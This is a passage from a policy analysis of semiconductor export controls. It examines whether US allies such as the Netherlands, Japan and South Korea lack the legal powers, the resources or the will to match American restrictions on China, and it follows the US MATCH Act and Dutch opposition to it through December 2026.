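Because the allies have no Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), companies may avoid an allied control by moving production abroad. Allen and Goldston cite a dispute between two US allies. In July 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began requiring individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. A World Bank analysis from February 2023 found that Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because the chemicals no longer left Japan, but it defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

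Recommendation 3 is that allies should develop their own versions of the FDPR, with new legislation if necessary. The 2019 case shows why they might want one, but it may exaggerate how easily equipment makers could move production abroad. A chemical plant is probably easier to move than a lithography machine production line that depends on specialised German optics. A company would also have to take its know-how abroad, which governments can already restrict if that technology is listed.

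Japan also requires companies to report planned transfers of certain technologies to METI in advance, and METI asks for a licence application if discussions do not resolve its concerns. According to Thomson Reuters, the scheme has covered 19 technologies since January 2026. Unlike an FDPR equivalent, it cannot control know-how that has already left the country.

An allied FDPR would share the weakness Wolf sees in the American one. It would work only while foreign manufacturers needed the ally's technology, and it would give them a reason to replace it. The Netherlands would have a strong position in EUV lithography, where ASML has no competitor, but few allied suppliers are as hard to replace.

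*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Taiwan plans to align its rules with the American FDPR under a trade agreement with the United States, to stop restricted chips and servers from reaching China through Taiwan. This sounds more like enforcing American restrictions on goods that leave Taiwan than claiming authority over goods made elsewhere with Taiwanese technology, which Recommendation 3 would require.

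### Illustration: one machine under three countries' laws

Suppose a commercial factory in China makes 7-nanometre logic chips. No government lists it as a restricted buyer, and it has no known connection to weapons or the military. It wants to buy a type of advanced machine that is on the US, Dutch and Japanese export control lists, and later it needs a part and a repair. The table shows whether the supplier's home government would require a licence.

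| Transaction | American supplier | Dutch supplier | Japanese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed machine shipped from the home country | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same machine built and shipped by a subsidiary outside the United States, the EU and Japan | Yes, if the FDPR covers the machine and the subsidiary's country is not exempt | No | No |
| Unlisted spare part shipped from the home country | Yes, if the supplier knows that the part is for advanced-node production | No | No, unless METI tells the supplier to apply |
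| Repair visit by an engineer from the home country | Yes | No, unless the engineer supplies listed parts, software or technology | No, unless the engineer supplies listed parts, software or technology |

The subsidiary's host country could have its own controls, and the American FDPR might also apply to the Dutch or Japanese machine. The exceptions for repairs could matter a lot, because advanced machines may need listed parts or software. The Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply spare parts for machines already in China. If so, it used its existing licensing system to achieve some of what Recommendation 1 is meant to do.

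### China's broader powers

China has built export control powers much closer to the American ones. Its 2020 Export Control Law lets it control unlisted goods and services whenever their use could endanger its "national security or national interests", terms the law leaves largely undefined. A regulation on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024 added a list of restricted foreign buyers and allowed controls on particular destination countries. Article 49 of the regulation also lets China control foreign-made goods that are the direct product of Chinese technology or software, much as the FDPR does for the United States.

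Two days after the regulation took effect, China used these powers to ban exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States. In January 2025 it put 28 American companies on its new list of restricted buyers.

China has since used its export controls against Japan, a US ally. CIRS Group's *China Releases List of Export Controls on Japanese Entities* (2026) reports that it listed 20 Japanese organisations in February 2026, including Mitsubishi Shipbuilding. On 29 June it added 20 more, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026), and put another 20 on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the goods or for what. A legal analysis published by Mondaq describes a broader ban on dual-use exports to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military.

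The June listings also prohibit people and organisations outside China from passing Chinese dual-use items to the listed Japanese buyers. *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China imposed the same restriction on ten American organisations that month. These measures apply abroad, but only to goods that originate in China. Article 49 can also cover goods made entirely in other countries.

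China's powers are broad largely because the term "national interests" is vague. Allied governments might find such a standard harder to defend. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, exporters can challenge a licence refusal in court, although the Semiconductor Industry Association says Taiwanese courts generally defer to the export control agency.

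## Is the obstacle law, resources or willingness?

An ally may have a legal power and still not use it. Allen and Goldston think effective export controls need authority, capacity and will. Authority is the legal power to impose controls. Capacity is the money, staff and technology to process licences and catch violators. Will is a government's desire to use both for a particular purpose, such as keeping advanced-node chips from China. Most of their study is about authority, but they think it explains only part of the gap between American and allied controls.

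### What allies have done with existing laws

Allen and Goldston start with the chipmaking equipment controls of 2023. The Netherlands and Japan adopted these under existing laws, so a lack of legal authority cannot explain why neither government had acted earlier. Allen and Goldston then argue that allies could also restrict repairs and advice if they read their rules on weapons-related services as broadly as the United States reads its own. They also have some evidence that governments can change their minds about what the law allows. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions that they had thought would require new legislation.

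The 2023 controls are good evidence, but only about control lists. A government that can add a machine to its control list may still be unable to restrict repair visits or sales to a named buyer. The officials' remark might provide evidence about these other measures, but Allen and Goldston do not identify the countries, the laws or the restrictions, so readers cannot tell how broadly any government interpreted an old power.

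It is also unclear whether what worked against Russia would work against China. Governments can use many export control powers only in certain circumstances. Japan, for example, can act alone only if an export would obstruct international peace and security. A government can show this more easily for goods going to an invading army than for goods going to a commercial chip factory. Officials might therefore be right that a law covers the first case but doubt that it covers the second.

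The EU's common list is a later and better-documented example. In 2025 the European Commission extended it beyond what the multilateral regimes had agreed. The Commission had held the power to do this since 2021 and used it after all 27 member governments had accepted the controls. The main change was therefore political, which fits Allen and Goldston's argument better than anything they could cite in March 2025.

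### Where the law gets in the way

Allen and Goldston write that allies have "most or all" of the legal powers they need to strengthen their export controls. But they also call the allies' tool kit "far narrower" than the American one and accept that an equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) might need new legislation.

These statements are compatible if strengthening controls means doing more than allies do now rather than matching the United States. An ally could list more machines and refuse more licences without gaining any power over goods made abroad. But that leaves open how much of the gap between American and allied controls is due to law.

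If restrictions on a single country need EU sanctions, as German officials told CSIS, one government can block the other 26. One government's unwillingness then becomes a legal obstacle for the others. Allen and Goldston write that the EU turned to sanctions against Russia because of the limits of its export control system, so the response to Russia also shows that European governments had to look outside export control law when they wanted to act forcefully.

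The best reply to the view that law is the obstacle is that existing law includes sanctions, and governments reached the unanimity these require in 2022. Governments can also refuse every Chinese application under country-neutral rules. An ordinary export control system can even single out one country, as Japan's did in 2019 when it restricted chemicals for South Korea.

South Korea had the clearest legal obstacle. Before the August 2024 amendment to its Foreign Trade Act, it could not have used its national list to join the Dutch and Japanese controls. Yet its policy on Russia changed before the Act did. South Korea stayed out of the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, but aligned itself with international sanctions and export controls in March 2022. Allen and Goldston do not explain which legal powers it used. The Act's old wording probably delayed South Korea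 on chips, but by March 2025, seven months after the amendment, it still had not used the amended Act for advanced chip technology.

### Why allies have hesitated

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their equipment controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Allen and Goldston argue that this gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. They cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

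A rise of about 70 percent just before the controls took full effect suggests stockpiling. However, these totals do not separate machines that would soon need a licence from those that would not, and Chinese chipmakers may have been expanding anyway.

The delay is also weak evidence of unwillingness, since governments need time to draft rules and companies need time to prepare for them. But the law does not seem to require a long notice period. The Dutch government announced its next extension of the controls on 6 September 2024 and applied it the following day, although by then it only had to amend an existing regulation. Allen and Goldston leave open whether the allies' earlier reluctance came from a lack of political will or from poor American diplomacy.

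Allied governments have commercial reasons to hesitate. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. In 2022 Chinese customers bought roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, though this includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products in China. The Korean chipmakers SK Hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion in factories in Dalian and Xi'an, China, in 2020 and 2021.

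US allies also fear retaliation. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, warned that "China won't just swallow this" as the Dutch government moved closer to American policy. When Japan proposed more controls in January 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures". In 2026, China imposed export restrictions on 40 Japanese organisations. These restrictions were aimed at Japan's military, not its chip controls, but they show that China is willing to use such measures against a US ally.

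Some governments also doubt the security case. Allen and Goldston quote former US officials saying that allied governments do "not really understand" why Washington imposed controls specific to China. This describes some allies better than others. In October 2020 a Dutch defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would increase the chance that a NATO country would have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so the Dutch government had to consider American pressure as well as its own security.

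Germany may be a clearer case of reluctance. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that senior US officials had asked Germany to stop shipments of Carl Zeiss optical components to China, and that it was unwilling to act. The German government would have had to justify listing the components or blocking individual sales, but it did not obviously lack the power to do either.

### Whether governments can enforce their controls

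A government that has the necessary laws and is willing to use them still needs people to examine licence applications and investigate suspicious shipments. Allen and Goldston recommend that the United States and its allies spend more on both (Recommendation 5). They write that American investment "dwarfs that of its allies". Their one supporting comparison is that the United States allocated $222.4 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office, BAFA, for 2025.

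The budget comparison is weaker than it looks. The American figure comes from a Commerce Department budget document of March 2023, months before the fiscal year began, so it is what the administration requested and not necessarily what Congress approved. Germany's economy is about a sixth the size of America's, so half the BIS budget would be a relatively large sum. But BAFA is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, so some of its budget presumably pays for other work. The study gives no figures for the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

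There is better evidence that the United States lacks capacity. The licensing workload at BIS has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for this work has barely grown after inflation. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran the agency, was asked whether its data analysis tools were good enough and answered with "an emphatic no". Staff were using systems introduced in 2006 and 2008. In February 2025, while the United States was asking allies to enforce more, its Justice Department disbanded a unit that investigated companies for export control violations and other crimes related to national security.

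Recommendation 4 is to make penalties large enough to deter violations. In November 2024 BIS fined the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000, about 3 percent of the value of the shipments, for sending wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List. A company could treat such a fine as a small cost of doing business, and Allen and Goldston suggest that governments also consider personal fines or prison for those responsible.

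But BIS described this fine as mitigated, so it may not be typical. The agency had also fined Seagate, a maker of data storage devices, $300 million, and a senior official called that a "down payment" on tougher enforcement. Both penalties are American, so they are good reasons for the United States to review its own practice, but they do not show that allied penalties are too low.

### Pressure through American law

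The United States can also give an ally more reason to adopt its own controls. South Korea had no exemption from the December 2024 version of the FDPR, so the rule covered its chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory used in AI chips) even when companies shipped them from South Korea. The Korean government could win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls. It would then administer the restrictions itself, and Korean exporters would no longer need to apply to Washington.

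American pressure may explain why South Korea later added AI chips and chipmaking equipment to its export control list. But the government had obtained the necessary change to its Foreign Trade Act before the American rule came out, so it may have been moving in this direction anyway.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, would put a deadline on allied cooperation. A bipartisan group of representatives introduced it on 2 April 2026. If it became law in this form, American officials would immediately have to ask allied countries that make advanced chipmaking equipment to adopt two kinds of restriction:

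- They would have to block sales and servicing of this equipment throughout China and in a few other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- They would also have to stop a much wider range of goods, and all servicing, from reaching Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips or belong to certain companies, such as Huawei.

After 150 days, the officials would certify to Congress that all the allies had done this or list those that had not. The United States would then claim jurisdiction over equipment exported from the listed countries and impose the restrictions itself. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allied governments were taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defense and energy agreed. If an ally later adopted the controls, the United States could lift its own. The act would expire after five years.

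The legal basis for this would be similar to that of the December 2024 rule. The House bill covers foreign-made products containing any controlled American content and presumes that chips were made with American technology, so almost any modern machine would qualify. BIS could also act indirectly by restricting the use of essential American components in foreign machines.

The House bill would go well beyond current Dutch controls. It covers all immersion DUV lithography machines, which print circuit patterns through a thin layer of water, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch licence requirements depend on overlay, which is a machine's alignment accuracy. The bill generally exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and operate, which would seem to protect the Samsung and SK Hynix plants.

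The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, has the same deadline and extension but emphasizes diplomacy more. Its sponsors call a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and mention positive incentives. Officials would have to assess each ally separately. Before imposing American controls on one, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially harm national security. This version has no expiry date.

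Both versions treat willingness as the main obstacle. They would accept allied policies that have "the same practical effect" as American law without copying it. The Netherlands could therefore meet the equipment requirement by listing more machines and refusing all Chinese applications. But it would also have to stop unlisted goods and repairs from reaching commercial chip factories, which Dutch and EU law do not clearly allow. Japan would have a similar problem.

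New legislation could easily take longer than 150 or even 240 days. The European Commission ordered a review of its export control system in 2011, and the regulation that followed became law only in 2021. A willing government could therefore miss the deadline for legal reasons, and the United States would then impose its own controls.

### The case for the bill and the European objections

The sponsors argue in both texts that China is exploiting gaps between American and allied controls, and that export controls on chipmaking equipment are among America's most effective defences. They want to reduce circumvention and "ensure a level global playing field". The second aim is partly commercial, because American suppliers lose sales when foreign competitors can still supply the same factories. A deadline could also limit stockpiling if allies would otherwise negotiate for longer. But 150 days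 is about as long as the 2023 delay, and the sponsors acknowledge that an extension would give China more time to stockpile.

The Dutch government objects above all to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported in November that the government considered the US bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners. Later that month, the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

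Dutch members of parliament also argued, in a letter to Congress in early December, that the bill risked undermining the technological advantage it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This could happen if ASML had less money for research, or if Chinese customers put more effort into replacing its machines. Allen thinks withholding EUV machines has held Chinese chipmakers back for years, so withholding the most advanced equipment may be worth the lost sales. The case for withholding older DUV machines is less clear.

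Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) describes European concern as growing. European objections to American export controls predate the bill. In January 2025 two senior European commissioners objected to the AI Diffusion Framework, saying EU countries should be able to buy advanced American AI chips "without limitations".

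These objections support Allen and Goldston's view that law is only part of the problem. The Netherlands already restricts many ASML machines under its own law. Its ministers oppose the bill because they want to keep control of that policy and think the American restrictions go too far. More pressure might secure stricter controls, but it could also make Dutch politicians less willing to cooperate on enforcement. BIS would then have to police foreign companies with less help, using systems its own leadership has called inadequate.

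### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This gave the measures a much better chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century.

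Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the plan for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators had kept the 150-day period but softened the servicing rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original texts required officials to refuse it.

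Congress had not yet passed the defence bill on 7 December, when *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington asking for changes.
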